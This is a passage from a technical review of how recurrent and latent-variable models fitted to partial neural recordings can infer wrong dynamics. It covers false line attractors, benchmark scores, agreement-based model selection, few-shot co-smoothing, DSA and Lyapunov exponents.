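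Qian and colleagues proved that if the teacher is normal and the weight penalty is negligible, the student cannot have a time constant longer than the teacher's longest. In a normal network, the connections can make a neuron fluctuate strongly only through slow patterns, so a student that fits strong fluctuations with slow patterns does not overestimate the longest time constant.

For example, suppose two neurons excite each other with a weight of 0.5. The teacher's time constants are 2τ and 0.67τ. A student fitted to only one of the neurons has a self-connection of 0.25 and a time constant of 1.33τ, which lies between the teacher's two. But no neuron in the teacher excites itself directly. The student's self-connection stands for the loop through the unrecorded neuron, so a weight in a fitted network shouldn't be read as a synapse even when the time constants are reasonable.

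They also showed that if a symmetric teacher has a good enough line attractor, its student has one too. With the eigenvalues from the first experiment, a randomly oriented slow pattern and 5% of the neurons recorded, their bound guarantees that the student has one time constant of at least about 30τ and that all the others are at most 1.25τ. The true value is 1,000τ, so the bound shows that the slow direction exists but gives little information about how long the memory lasts.

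Given these results, a line attractor in a fitted student doesn't establish that the network has one. When only some of the neurons are recorded, the student usually reproduces a real line attractor, but it can also produce one when the network has none.

### Low-rank networks and false oscillations

The second kind of non-normal teacher has low-rank connectivity, a popular model of cortical circuits. With rank 1, the weights are B = mnᵀ. The network sums its activity, weighted by the pattern n, and sends the total back to the neurons in proportion to the pattern m. If m and n are at right angles, the returned signal does not excite n again, so the network acts like a two-link chain with a strong connection, and all its eigenvalues are zero.

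Qian and colleagues showed mathematically that the student has r eigenvalues close to 1 when the teacher has strong connections of rank r. In simulations with 5% of the neurons recorded, the student had one false slow direction when the teacher had rank 2, and two when it had rank 3. The number was r − 1 instead of r because the recordings were finite and the noise was weak. A longer recording would not solve the problem, since the student has more false slow directions with unlimited data.

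In a linear network, an eigenvalue above 1 would make activity grow forever, so a student fitted to stable activity does not learn one. A nonlinear network can have such eigenvalues because its response saturates, which keeps activity bounded. When Qian and colleagues replaced Bz with B tanh(z), some students had eigenvalues above 1 at the origin where the teacher had none. These students had an unstable resting state and could oscillate indefinitely (a limit cycle). In one set of experiments, the teacher's largest eigenvalues were 0.5 ± 0.5i, so small disturbances spiraled back to rest. In other experiments, students had stable fixed points that the teacher lacked, or were missing some of the teacher's.

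Four fitting methods, including the regression above and ordinary training by backpropagation through time, all produced the wrong attractors when only 5% or 10% of the neurons were recorded, so the fitting method was not the cause. The argument about small models suggests that LFADS and the neural ODE autoencoders are also susceptible, but the tests did not include them.

### More neurons or more latent variables

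A student with extra hidden neurons could in principle represent the teacher's unrecorded ones. For the two-neuron chain, one extra neuron could express the true solution. Qian and colleagues added 200 hidden neurons to a student that saw 10% of a non-normal teacher, and the student still overestimated the eigenvalues. Extra neurons therefore don't guarantee that a student learns the right mechanism. They may still help in other cases, because this student had only about 250 neurons in total and the teacher had 500.

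Recording more neurons is not enough either if the researcher then fits a small latent model. Many researchers choose the fewest latent variables that explain a set share of the variance. Qian and colleagues say this rule would select at most two for the two integrators. A model that small can produce a long memory only if it has large eigenvalues. The chain's activity has few dimensions even though its mechanism requires many. In the tests on chaotic systems and the three-bit memory, extra dimensions led to features that the true systems lacked, so using fewer latent variables can replace one kind of error with another.

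Recording few neurons also causes ordinary sampling error. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* considers an observer who knows the true equations and how each recorded neuron relates to the latent state. The observer's reconstruction is right on average, but with very sparse sampling it can differ greatly from the truth, depending on which neurons are recorded. Larger recordings reduce this random error. The false line attractor is a systematic error, so averaging over many small samples would not remove it.

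A model can also make up for the missing neurons by using the past activity of the recorded ones, which is called delay embedding. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield, 2022) explains how this lets a model account implicitly for unobserved variables when it predicts the observed ones. But good prediction may not reveal the mechanism. When Qian and colleagues plotted delay embeddings of their two integrators, with up to 20 delays, the plots did not appear to distinguish the line attractor from the chain.

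Knowing the wiring can help. In the simulated zebrafish of *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, one population of neurons depends on input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections between them and relied on false recurrent dynamics within the receiving population, much as a student network replaces an unrecorded input with a self-connection. A second model, given which connections exist between the two populations but not their strengths, recovered the sign and pattern of those strengths.

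### Disturbing a suspected line attractor

Neuroscientists have inferred line attractors from real recordings in this way. Nair and colleagues found one in the hypothalamus that encodes an aggressive state, and *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* used a version of LFADS to find one that integrates reward history. The simulations show that a good fit with one long time constant is not enough to establish a line attractor, though they don't show that either finding is wrong. Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test requires disturbing the neural activity.

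The right disturbance would clearly distinguish the two integrators. In the line attractor, 99.5% of a push along the slow pattern remains after 5τ. In a simple chain, less than 1% of a push to the last pattern remains by then, while a push to the pattern ten links earlier has its greatest effect on the last pattern after 10τ.

A push that excites every pattern in the chain equally would reveal much less, because the activity would persist until the signal reached the end of the chain, which looks like a line attractor. The input in the first experiment excited the patterns equally, so stimulation that imitates the natural input could fail to distinguish a chain from a line attractor. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the neurons.

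Experiments of this kind have begun. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) followed up the hypothalamus result with targeted disturbances and reported causal support for it. In the motor cortex of monkeys, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues found that models with unconstrained weights did not readily predict the response to stimulation. Qian and colleagues note that models with low-rank weights did capture how quickly the activity recovered.

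Simulated disturbances can also reveal differences between fitted models that are not apparent from their eigenvalues. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* compares two models with similar eigenvalues. After a brief pulse, activity gradually decays in one but first grows in the other, which is therefore strongly non-normal. In the zebrafish simulation, the unconstrained model responded to a disturbance with oscillations that the true circuit did not produce. A pulse applied only to a fitted model shows only how that model behaves. Testing the brain's mechanism requires comparing the model's response with the real circuit's.

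That comparison requires knowing how stimulating particular neurons changes the model's latent state, which the recording may not determine. Stimulation can also make part of the recording unusable. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* discards the channels at stimulated sites in human brain recordings because the signal there saturates. Without those channels, different latent states may produce the same readout. The paper proves that a model can still recover the latent state up to an affine map under certain conditions, including that the data for every combination of missing channels also contain moments without stimulation.

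## Choosing a model when the truth is unknown

Disturbing a circuit is often impractical, so researchers usually have to choose among fitted models using the recording alone. They can measure how well each model predicts spikes and apply indirect checks such as cycle-consistency. Two groups used simulated data to test how often choosing a model because it predicts well leads to the wrong one, and each proposed a further check.

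### A public contest in prediction

Before 2021, developers tested their models on different recordings with different scores, which made progress hard to track. Pei and colleagues therefore built the Neural Latents Benchmark from four sets of monkey recordings:

- **Maze:** 182 neurons in motor and premotor cortex during 2,869 reaches around virtual barriers.
- **Random targets:** 130 neurons in motor cortex during 15 minutes of continuous reaching.
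- **Bump:** 65 neurons in an area that senses the body's movement. In half of the 462 trials, a device unexpectedly pushed the monkey's arm.
- **Timing:** 54 neurons in frontal cortex while the monkey estimated a time interval and reproduced it.

A model without inputs can describe the maze reaches well, because the monkey prepares each one in advance. Arm bumps and new targets arrive unpredictably, so a model has to infer inputs in tasks with these events.

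The benchmark's main score, co-smoothing, requires only predicted firing rates, so it works for any kind of model. To discourage tuning to the test, Pei and colleagues kept the test spikes on a private server. Their first results, in bits per spike, can be compared within a column but not between columns:

| Model | Maze | Random targets | Bump | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed spikes | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.120 |
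| GPFA | 0.187 | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.118 |
| Switching linear system | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.120 |
| Neural Data Transformer | 0.329 | 0.160 | 0.267 | 0.162 |
| AutoLFADS | 0.346 | 0.192 | 0.259 | 0.181 |

Deep networks generally predicted best and were the only models that clearly beat simple smoothing on the timing data. But the table shows that co-smoothing reveals little about dynamics. The Neural Data Transformer has no explicit rule for how a latent state changes, yet it scored close to AutoLFADS on the maze data and slightly higher on the bump data. It even predicted future maze activity well, at 0.209 bits per spike against 0.239 for AutoLFADS.

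Pei and colleagues also measured how well a linear map from the inferred rates predicted the monkey's hand movements. Smoothing the AutoLFADS rates improved this prediction but lowered the co-smoothing score, so the best model can depend on which score is used. They left developing a measure of interpretability to future work.

The benchmark received hundreds of submissions in just over four years. According to the Neural Latents Benchmark website, the organizers stopped accepting new ones in January 2026 because they could no longer host the contest. They also published the test spikes, so developers can now compute the scores themselves, but can also tune their models to the test data more easily. A small lead over an older entry is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. The organizers hope developers will report scores from several random initializations.

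### Landscapes that predict equally well

Even with untouched test data, the best predictor may have the wrong dynamics. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, demonstrated this with a model whose dynamics can be read from a single curve. Its one latent variable follows

dz/dt = −D · Φ′(z) + √(2D) · ξ(t).

Φ is a landscape whose slope Φ′ pushes the state downhill, while noise ξ moves it randomly. D sets the strength of both effects. The bottom of a well is an attractor. For example, the one-bit memory without input has Φ = z⁴/4 − z²/2, with wells at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. Over a long time, the density of states is p(z) = e^(−Φ(z)), so the state spends most of its time in the wells.

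Genkin and Engel simulated a neuron that fired at 100(z + 1) spikes per second, with z between −1 and 1. They gave the fitted model the correct firing function and the correct D, so it had to learn only the landscape Φ. The algorithm started from a simple landscape and changed it slightly at each iteration to make the training spikes more probable. Each iteration produced a new model, so a single run gave many candidates to choose from.

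The true wells appeared first. As training continued, the landscape developed extra dips that fitted noise in the training spikes. Performance on new spikes improved quickly at first and then stayed nearly level, while the landscape went from correct to wrong. In one run, the landscapes at iterations 50, 4,475 and 31,518 had different features, but they generated spikes at almost the same average interval (10.2, 9.7 and 10.0 milliseconds). With fresh training spikes at every iteration, the algorithm reliably recovered the true landscape, so the limited data caused the extra dips.

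The usual rule is to pick the iteration that best predicts a validation set. But validation spikes are noisy too, and when many models predict almost equally well, this noise can determine which one is selected. The selected model matched the true dynamics on some simulated datasets but had spurious wells on others. Versteeg and colleagues likewise warn in the Toolkit paper that the length of training can greatly change the inferred dynamics while prediction remains good.

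### Features that two halves of the data share

True features should appear in every sample of the data, while features that come from noise should differ from sample to sample. Genkin and Engel therefore split the spikes in half, fitted a series of landscapes to each half, and looked for features that both series shared.

The two series can't simply be matched by iteration, because a feature may appear earlier in one than in the other. Genkin and Engel matched them by complexity instead. Up to a constant factor, their measure is

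complexity = ∫ Φ′(z)² · p(z) dz,

which is zero for a flat landscape and grows with the steepness of the slopes that the state visits. Suppose p(z) rises and falls in k equal waves, between 0.1 and 0.9. The complexity is then about 4 for one well, 16 for two and 36 for three.

Complexity alone doesn't determine the landscape. Two shallower wells, with p(z) varying between 0.28 and 0.72, also have a complexity of about 4. So the method also compares the shapes of the two densities, using

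divergence = ½ ∫ [p₁(z) − p₂(z)] · ln[p₁(z)/p₂(z)] dz.

The divergence between two densities is zero if they are identical and about 0.01 if one is flat and the other has a 20% ripple. At each level of complexity, the method finds the most similar pair of landscapes, one from each half of the data. It selects the complexity at which the divergence between them reaches a threshold, which Genkin and Engel set at 0.01.

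They compared this method with selection by prediction in 270 simulations. The true landscape had one, two or three wells, the noise had three levels, and the data contained about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 spikes. A selected model counted as good if its divergence from the truth was within 0.02 of the lowest in its run. Otherwise it had invented features if it came from a later iteration than the best model, and missing features if it came from an earlier one. Adding up the published counts gives:

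| Spikes | Selection by prediction: good / invented / missing | Selection by agreement: good / invented / missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 / 37 / 16 | 29 / 1 / 60 |
| 20,000 | 60 / 24 / 5 | 70 / 0 / 20 |
| 200,000 | 82 / 5 / 3 | 90 / 0 / 0 |

(Each row covers 90 simulations, but one published set of prediction counts at 20,000 spikes adds up to nine instead of ten.)

Selecting models by agreement almost eliminated invented features, but it often chose landscapes that were too simple. With 2,000 spikes, it found a good model less often than selecting by prediction did. With 20,000 spikes and two wells, agreement succeeded in 29 of 30 simulations and prediction in 20. With three wells, agreement succeeded in only 12 of 30 and prediction in 19. Genkin and Engel prefer missing features to inventing them, because a method should favor the simpler explanation when it has too little data. With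 a higher threshold, the method would miss fewer features but invent more.

Choosing a model by agreement between the two halves of the data gave the right result every time with 200,000 spikes, but a neuron that fires 10 spikes per second takes more than five hours to produce that many. With less data, a researcher can be more confident that a well supported by both halves is real than that there are no other wells.

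Genkin and Engel applied the method to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, which switch irregularly between vigorous and faint firing. These switches could be fluctuations around one stable state or jumps between two. With about 6,000 spikes in each sample, the method found two wells, and the results were consistent across recording channels. In simulations, the method rarely finds features that aren't there, so this is good evidence for two states if the model's assumptions about noise and firing rates hold.

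Later work extended the method to activity that changes over the course of a trial. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (2021) compares the densities from the two halves at every moment and adds up the differences. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each density with the average of the two. The documentation for testbrainflow, software for this method, describes this measure as numerically more stable than the one from 2020. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) also selects models by agreement, using recordings made during decisions.

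Applying the method to LFADS would be harder because a researcher would need a way to match the complexity of two networks and compare their dynamics despite different coordinates. Genkin and Engel considered a suitable measure of complexity for neural networks an open problem.

### What a few trials reveal about surplus activity

Dabholkar and Barak approached the problem through the readout, which had hidden the extra states of some models in their four-state experiment. They predicted the true state from the inferred state to find features the model had missed, and the inferred state from the true state to find features the model had added.

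In the version published in December 2025, Dabholkar and Barak repeated the test with a recurrent network that stored two bits. They fitted 30 sequential autoencoders, with 3 to 64 latent dimensions, to its simulated spikes. Models with better co-smoothing scores also encoded the true state more accurately. But among models with high scores, co-smoothing was a poor indicator of surplus activity. One had little beyond the four stable states that two bits require, while another also had irrelevant variation in a third direction.

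Their remedy is few-shot co-smoothing. After training a model, they freeze its encoder and dynamics and fit a new readout from the latent state to a group of neurons, using only k trials. They measure how well this readout predicts the same neurons' activity on test trials. Because the result depends on which k trials they use, they repeat the procedure with other sets and average the scores.

Surplus activity makes the new readout harder to learn. Suppose a neuron has the same firing probability B in two successive time bins. A good model uses one state for both bins, so k trials provide 2k observations to estimate B. A bad model uses a separate state for each bin, so each estimate has only k observations and twice the variance. Over the two bins, the expected loss of log-likelihood is about 1/(2k) for the good model and 1/k for the bad one. With six trials, the losses are 0.083 and 0.167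 nats. With 1,000 trials, they differ by only 0.0005 nats, so ordinary co-smoothing, which uses all the training trials, barely penalizes the extra state.

Dabholkar and Barak derived a similar result for continuous latent variables. Let the model have p variables, of which one is the true state with variance 1 and the others are unrelated noise with standard deviation σ. Each trial provides one observation, and the readout uses the smallest weights that fit the k observations best. If p and k are large and k is smaller than p, the surplus variables bias the predictions, adding a squared error of

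γ(γ − 1) / (γ − 1 + 1/σ²)², where γ = p/k.

For 50 variables and 10 trials, this error is 0.8 if σ = 1 but about 0.002 if σ = 0.1. With more trials than variables, the bias disappears and the size of the surplus variables no longer matters.

Few-shot co-smoothing can therefore miss invented features of small amplitude, and its result can depend on the choice of coordinates. In this example, shrinking the surplus variables to a tenth of their size, and adjusting the dynamics and the original readout to match, would leave every predicted rate unchanged but make the surplus almost undetectable.

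In the simulations, few-shot co-smoothing distinguished between models that ordinary co-smoothing could not tell apart. Among models with nearly the best co-smoothing scores, those with better few-shot scores tended to have less surplus activity. This held for the two-bit network with two trials and for the four-state system with six trials. Dabholkar and Barak also made ordinary co-smoothing harder by giving the four-state models only 5 neurons as input instead of 20. The scores fell but still didn't identify the better models, so the advantage of few-shot co-smoothing comes from the small number of trials, not from difficulty in general.

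### Predicting one model's state from another's

The true state is unknown in real recordings, so Dabholkar and Barak could not use it to check few-shot co-smoothing and compared the models with one another instead. They reasoned that models with high co-smoothing all contain the true state but differ in their surplus activity. The latent state of a model with little surplus should therefore be easy to predict from the states of the others. In cross-decoding, they fitted a linear map from each model's state to every other model's state and computed the map's error, 1 − R². A model's score is the average error in predicting its state from the others, so lower is better.

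The initial selection for high co-smoothing is essential because a model whose latent state is nearly constant, or contains only one of two true variables, could also be easy to predict.

For the four-state system, the cross-decoding score was closely related to the true amount of surplus activity, more so than few-shot co-smoothing. But cross-decoding requires training many models, and a model's score depends on the others in the comparison. Few-shot co-smoothing evaluates each model separately, which makes it more suitable for a public benchmark.

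Dabholkar and Barak then trained 200 LFADS models and 120 STNDT models on the maze recordings and kept those with the best co-smoothing scores. STNDT is a later transformer that also lacks an explicit rule for the latent dynamics. Among the selected models of each kind, better few-shot scores correlated with lower cross-decoding errors, but better ordinary co-smoothing scores did not. The LFADS models with the lowest and highest cross-decoding errors differed by only 0.0004 bits per spike in ordinary co-smoothing. In the published version, Dabholkar and Barak tested STNDT on one dataset from each of the benchmark's four tasks and again reported a correlation between few-shot scores and cross-decoding errors.

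Several choices weaken this evidence. Few-shot scores fell below zero with 32 or fewer trials from the maze data, so Dabholkar and Barak used 128 of the 1,721 training trials. They chose this number and a penalty on large readout weights partly because these settings separated the models. They also reused neurons that had contributed to the models' training. Both checks favor latent states without surplus activity, so a correlation between the checks doesn't confirm that the preferred models are right.

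Neither check examines the rule that produces the latent state, so both work on a transformer that has no such rule. For LFADS, Dabholkar and Barak used the layer just before the readout. That layer contains the factors, not the generator's full state, so the checks could miss surplus generator activity that never reaches the factors.

### When models agree on the same mistake

Suppose a researcher estimates a property θ of the dynamics, such as the depth of a well, from two halves of a recording. Each estimate contains the same systematic error b, which comes from the method, and its own random error ε:

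θ̂₁ = θ + b + ε₁

θ̂₂ = θ + b + ε₂

Two estimates with the same bias, θ + b + ε₁ and θ + b + ε₂, differ by ε₁ − ε₂ because the true value θ and the bias b cancel. Close agreement between them shows that the random errors are small, but it doesn't limit the size of b.

Genkin and Engel's simulations included one such shared error, because landscapes from both halves can be too simple in the same way. The documentation for neuralflow, software for their method, shows two landscapes of low complexity that overlap tightly but differ from the true one. Genkin and Engel gave the models the correct firing function and D in the simulations, so these did not include errors in either. For the visual cortex, they had to assume both, so any error in those assumptions affects both halves.

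More data can strengthen agreement on a wrong answer. For example, if a recording includes only the last neuron of a two-neuron chain, the estimates from the recording's two halves both get closer to the false self-connection of 1/3 as the recording gets longer. The false line attractors that arise from unrecorded neurons could also pass a test of agreement between halves.

Cross-decoding relies on different models having different false features. On the phase-coded memory task, however, the LFADS models that Versteeg and colleagues examined shared a false separation between the two stimuli. If every model in a comparison has a similar false signal for the stimulus, that signal can be predicted from the other models, so cross-decoding does not penalize it. A correct model would also score well, but lacking the false signal would give it no advantage. Few-shot co-smoothing could still favor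 the correct model, because a false signal makes a readout harder to learn even if every other model shares it.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models make different assumptions. Dabholkar and Barak pooled 75 LFADS and 40 STNDT models with similar co-smoothing scores and found larger cross-decoding errors between the two kinds than within each, so some of the agreement within a kind must come from its architecture or training. The two kinds tended to agree on which models had the most surplus activity, which makes those judgments more credible. However, an average over the whole pool favors LFADS because it has more models.

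Using more varied models does not help if their latent states are right but their dynamics are wrong. The three models of the one-variable system, with coefficients of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, have identical latent states. They therefore have the same few-shot score, and each can predict the others' states perfectly, although only the first carries the state forward as the system does. A researcher has to compare the models' rules for updating the state to tell them apart.

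## Comparing the dynamics directly

Some scores are based on a rule estimated from each system's activity. Others use the model's own equations, or the trajectories it produces when run without data.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, which estimates a rule of change from each system's activity and then compares the two rules. Its first step is a delay embedding, which extends each state with its own past values. For a wave x(t) = cos(ωt), the present value alone does not determine the next one, because the wave could be rising or falling. One past value settles the matter, and the rule is linear:

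x(t+1) = 2cos(ω)·x(t) − x(t−1)

With enough past values, a linear rule can also approximate nonlinear dynamics, because the past values are usually nonlinear functions of the present state.

DSA then compresses the long list of values into r coordinates, v, rescales them to equal variance, and finds the matrix A that best predicts v(t+1) as A·v(t). With one such matrix for each system, the distance is

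d = min ‖A₁ − C·A₂·C⁻¹‖,

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices C (rotations and reflections) and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, if A₁ has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and A₂ has 0.5 and 0.9, a C that swaps the axes makes the distance zero. If A₂ has 0.9 and 0.8 instead, no rotation helps and the distance is 0.3.

Rotations are enough to undo any linear change of coordinates because of the rescaling. Suppose the second system is the first one with x′ = Hx, and Σ is the covariance of x. The rescaled states are v = Σ^(−1/2)x and v′ = (HΣHᵀ)^(−1/2)Hx, so v′ = Qv with

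Q = (HΣHᵀ)^(−1/2) · H · Σ^(1/2).

Multiplying out gives QQᵀ = I, so Q is orthogonal. Unlike State R², the rescaling also gives a small invented variable as much weight as a large one, provided the compression to r coordinates keeps the small variable.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-bit memory, using four architectures and two activation functions. Earlier work had found that such networks all store their bits at the corners of a cube. Procrustes analysis, which compares the shapes of two networks' activity after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible, grouped the networks by architecture. DSA gave distances close to zero for all pairs, and a classifier could not identify the architecture from them much better than chance.

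A score that rated every pair of networks as similar would pass that test too. Ostrow and colleagues therefore also simulated three kinds of network, 100 of each, with a point attractor, a line attractor or two stable states. They tuned the inputs so that the average activity looked the same in all of them. DSA separated the three kinds, but Procrustes analysis did not. The noise in the networks made this separation possible, as it did with residuals.

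*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) says that DSA captures nonlinear dynamics only if the user tunes the delay. DSA is also slow on large collections, because each pair of systems needs its own numerical search for C, and 240 networks form 28,680 pairs. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version.

### Mixed attractors and combined tasks

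Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with Procrustes analysis and with centered kernel alignment (CKA), another score based on the shape of activity. They added different noise to two copies of the same Lorenz activity and then halved the noise twice, which would not change an ideal score. Over 1,400 comparisons, DSA changed by 0.017, Procrustes by 0.039 and CKA by 0.045. In a second test, one copy also contained activity from another Lorenz attractor, and they gradually reduced this added activity. All three distances fell almost linearly, as they should, with an R² of 0.99 for DSA and 0.96 to 0.97 for the others.

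These margins are small, and the test favored DSA. Guilhot and colleagues chose DSA's settings, 33 delays spaced six steps apart, because they gave the best results on this same test. The other scores had no such settings to tune. The delays also span nearly all of a trial's 200 steps, which leaves only a few transitions per trial for estimating A.

The larger test used networks that learned to pick the weaker of two noisy signals after a delay. This task combines three simpler ones: picking the stronger signal, picking the weaker one, and picking the stronger one after a delay. One group of 72 networks learned the combined task freely. Other groups first learned some or all of the simpler tasks, then learned the combined one with only their input weights free to change. Earlier work suggested that networks with more pretraining would have dynamics closer to those of the freely trained group.

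The DSA distances followed this order. The median distance from the fully pretrained networks was 0.27 to the freely trained group, 0.34 to the partly pretrained group and 0.60 to untrained networks. Neither Procrustes nor CKA showed significant differences.

The evidence that DSA distinguishes full from partial pretraining is weaker. The two led to significantly different distances from the freely trained group overall (p = 0.016) and in GRUs (p = 0.046), but not in simpler recurrent networks (p = 0.22). DSA distance was also only loosely related to behavior, with differences in accuracy explaining about 12% of its variance across 3,456 pairs of networks. Nobody had worked out the true dynamics of each network, so the test shows only that DSA agrees with an expected order.

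### Curved coordinates and the meaning of shape

DSA's alignment can undo linear changes of coordinates, but Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that DSA can report a large distance between systems that are equivalent through a nonlinear change. In one example, they took a single variable that moves a fixed fraction of the way toward ½ at each step and rewrote the system in increasingly wavy coordinates, which leave its dynamics unchanged. The DSA distance, scaled by the number of coordinates, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8.

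DSA can also fail to distinguish systems that are not equivalent. One example is a pair of systems whose states are infinite sequences of symbols and whose rule shifts the sequence by one place. One system uses two symbols and the other three. The ideal linear operators that DSA is meant to approximate are the same for both, up to a change of coordinates of the kind DSA allows. But the first system has 2ⁿ states that repeat after n steps, and the second has 3ⁿ. An invertible map that matched the two systems' dynamics would preserve this number, so the systems are not equivalent.

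Godara and colleagues propose searching only over alignments that come from relabeling the states. On the wavy coordinates, the resulting distance never exceeded about 0.08. But they gave the method a family of relabelings that contained the right one, and the examples had one variable. For a population of neurons, a researcher would have to guess the family.

A difference in shape that remains after the best alignment may still be harmless, depending on what stays fixed when the coordinates change. If the stable states of the one-bit memory lie at −0.1 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1, and the noise, inputs and readout shrink with them, only the units have changed. But if the noise still has a standard deviation of 0.1, each stable state is one standard deviation from the threshold instead of ten, and the memory will often lose the stored bit. Shape also matters if another brain area reads the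 activity through connections of fixed strength.

Some differences in shape cannot come from a change of coordinates. In the phase-coded memory task, the fitted LFADS models had a separate ring of latent states for each stimulus, while the true rings overlapped. Where two true rings pass through the same state, no invertible function can split that state in two. The differences between architectures on the three-bit memory, by contrast, do not affect a claim about how the networks store bits, but would affect a claim about which network's activity most resembles a recording. Godara and colleagues likewise argue that the score should match the kind of equivalence a scientific claim requires.

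### Including the inputs

DSA estimates A from activity without considering what drove it. If a circuit with a coefficient of 0.5 receives independent pulses, regressing each state on the one before gives 0.5. If the same circuit receives a signal that fades with a coefficient of 0.9, the regression gives

(0.5 + 0.9) / (1 + 0.5 · 0.9) ≈ 0.97.

More delays would improve the prediction but would still mix the circuit's memory with the signal's. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, developed a version that separates the two. As *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) describes it, the method fits

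v(t+1) = A·v(t) + B·s(t),

where s is the input. It then compares the systems' controllability matrices, which consist of B, AB, A²B and so on and describe the effect of an input one, two, three or more steps later. The result splits into a distance between the internal dynamics and a distance between the ways the input enters.

This version could expose dynamical misattribution. The three models of the one-variable system produce the same activity, so ordinary DSA measures zero distance between them. When the regression includes each model's own inferred inputs, it recovers that model's coefficient. The controllability matrices then begin 1, 0.9, 0.81 for the first model, 1, 0.5, 0.25 for the second and 1, 0, 0 for the third. Identifying which model is correct still requires a reference, such as the true inputs to a simulated circuit. With a real recording, a researcher can only show that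 the fitted models disagree.

### Lyapunov exponents

A system with D variables has D Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, and together they form its Lyapunov spectrum. The Toolkit computes the spectrum by following a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q, along a trajectory. At each step it multiplies them by the Jacobian J and splits the result into new perpendicular directions and a triangular matrix R:

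JₜQₜ₋₁ = QₜRₜ

λᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ ln |(Rₜ)ᵢᵢ|

The diagonal entries of R give the growth in each direction, and each exponent is the average logarithm of its entry over T steps. For the Lorenz system, the exponents are about 0.91, 0 and −14.57 per unit of time. Their sum, −13.67, is the rate at which a small volume of states contracts. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension, here 2 + 0.91/14.57 ≈ 2.06, estimates the dimension of the attractor.

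The exponents can be compared without alignment because a smooth change of coordinates only rescales a displacement by bounded factors at the start and end, which have no effect on the average over a long run. They are also computed from the fitted rule rather than the activity. For the one-variable models with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5, the exponents are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and for the model without memory the exponent is minus infinity. The score therefore separates models that comparisons of latent states cannot distinguish.

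Versteeg and colleagues computed the largest exponent for their 35 neural ODEs of the three-bit memory. It was closest to the true network's exponent in models with 8 to 16 dimensions, which had also done best on the other scores. This agreement strengthens the case for those sizes because the exponent is computed from the learned dynamics.

A matching exponent is still weak evidence on its own. Near either stable state, the one-bit memory has an exponent of −2, but so does dz/dt = −2z, which has a single stable state and cannot store anything. The largest exponent also stays the same if a model invents a variable that decays faster than the slowest true direction. The full spectrum would reveal the extra variable, but a small model and a large known network have different numbers of exponents, so their spectra can never match completely.

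### Why a correct chaotic model can have a large error

Chaos also makes squared error at each step a misleading score for a model that runs freely, because a constant prediction can score better than the correct equations. Suppose a model has learned the Lorenz equations perfectly but starts with an error of 0.001. The error grows about a thousandfold in 7.6 time units, and soon afterwards the model's trajectory and the true one are practically unrelated. For a variable with variance σ², the expected squared error is then 2σ². A model that always outputs the variable's average has an expected squared error of only σ².

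*Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems via generative recurrent neural networks* (Koppe, Toutounji and colleagues, 2019) describes two models fitted to the Lorenz system. One had learned the chaotic attractor, and the other had learned a simple repeating loop. The loop model had the lower mean squared error, 1.4 compared with 2.48 for the chaotic model.

They therefore compared where the trajectories go and ignored when they get there. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of states in the true system and in the freely running model:

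D = ∫ p_true(x) · ln[p_true(x)/p_model(x)] dx

Suppose the true state spends half its time in each of two wells. A model that spends 90% of its time in one of them has a divergence of about 0.51, and a model that never visits one well has an infinite divergence. Invented behavior raises the divergence much less. If a model has the right distribution except that it spends 10% of its time in a region the true system never enters, the divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

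Koppe and colleagues fitted models with 8 to 14 latent variables to 100 noisy Lorenz trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. Only 15% to 35% of fits, depending on model size, reproduced the attractor's two lobes. Models with lower divergence tended to have more accurate Lyapunov exponents, but the correlation was just 0.27. The likelihood of the data also correlated only modestly with the divergence (−0.27), so a good fit was weak evidence that the model could reproduce the attractor on its own.

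For real recordings, where the true distribution is unknown, their score has a substitute that compares the latent states the model infers from the data with those it generates freely. On the Lorenz system, the substitute and the original score had a correlation of 0.72 on a logarithmic scale. The substitute checks whether the learned rule can sustain the inferred states, which reconstruction does not check. It will not detect invented states that appear in both distributions.

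A distribution of states doesn't show how fast the states change. A state that circles a ring twice as fast, or in the opposite direction, visits the same places equally often. The power spectrum, which gives the strength of a signal's fluctuations at each frequency, shows the difference in speed. Koppe and colleagues used it on the Van der Pol oscillator. About half of their fitted models had a stable loop like the true one, but many of these loops had the wrong frequency or size, and a low divergence did not guarantee the right frequencies. They also warn that correlating spectra has problems. For example, two sharp peaks at slightly different frequencies barely overlap, so a model with a small frequency error can score almost as low as one that doesn't oscillate at all.

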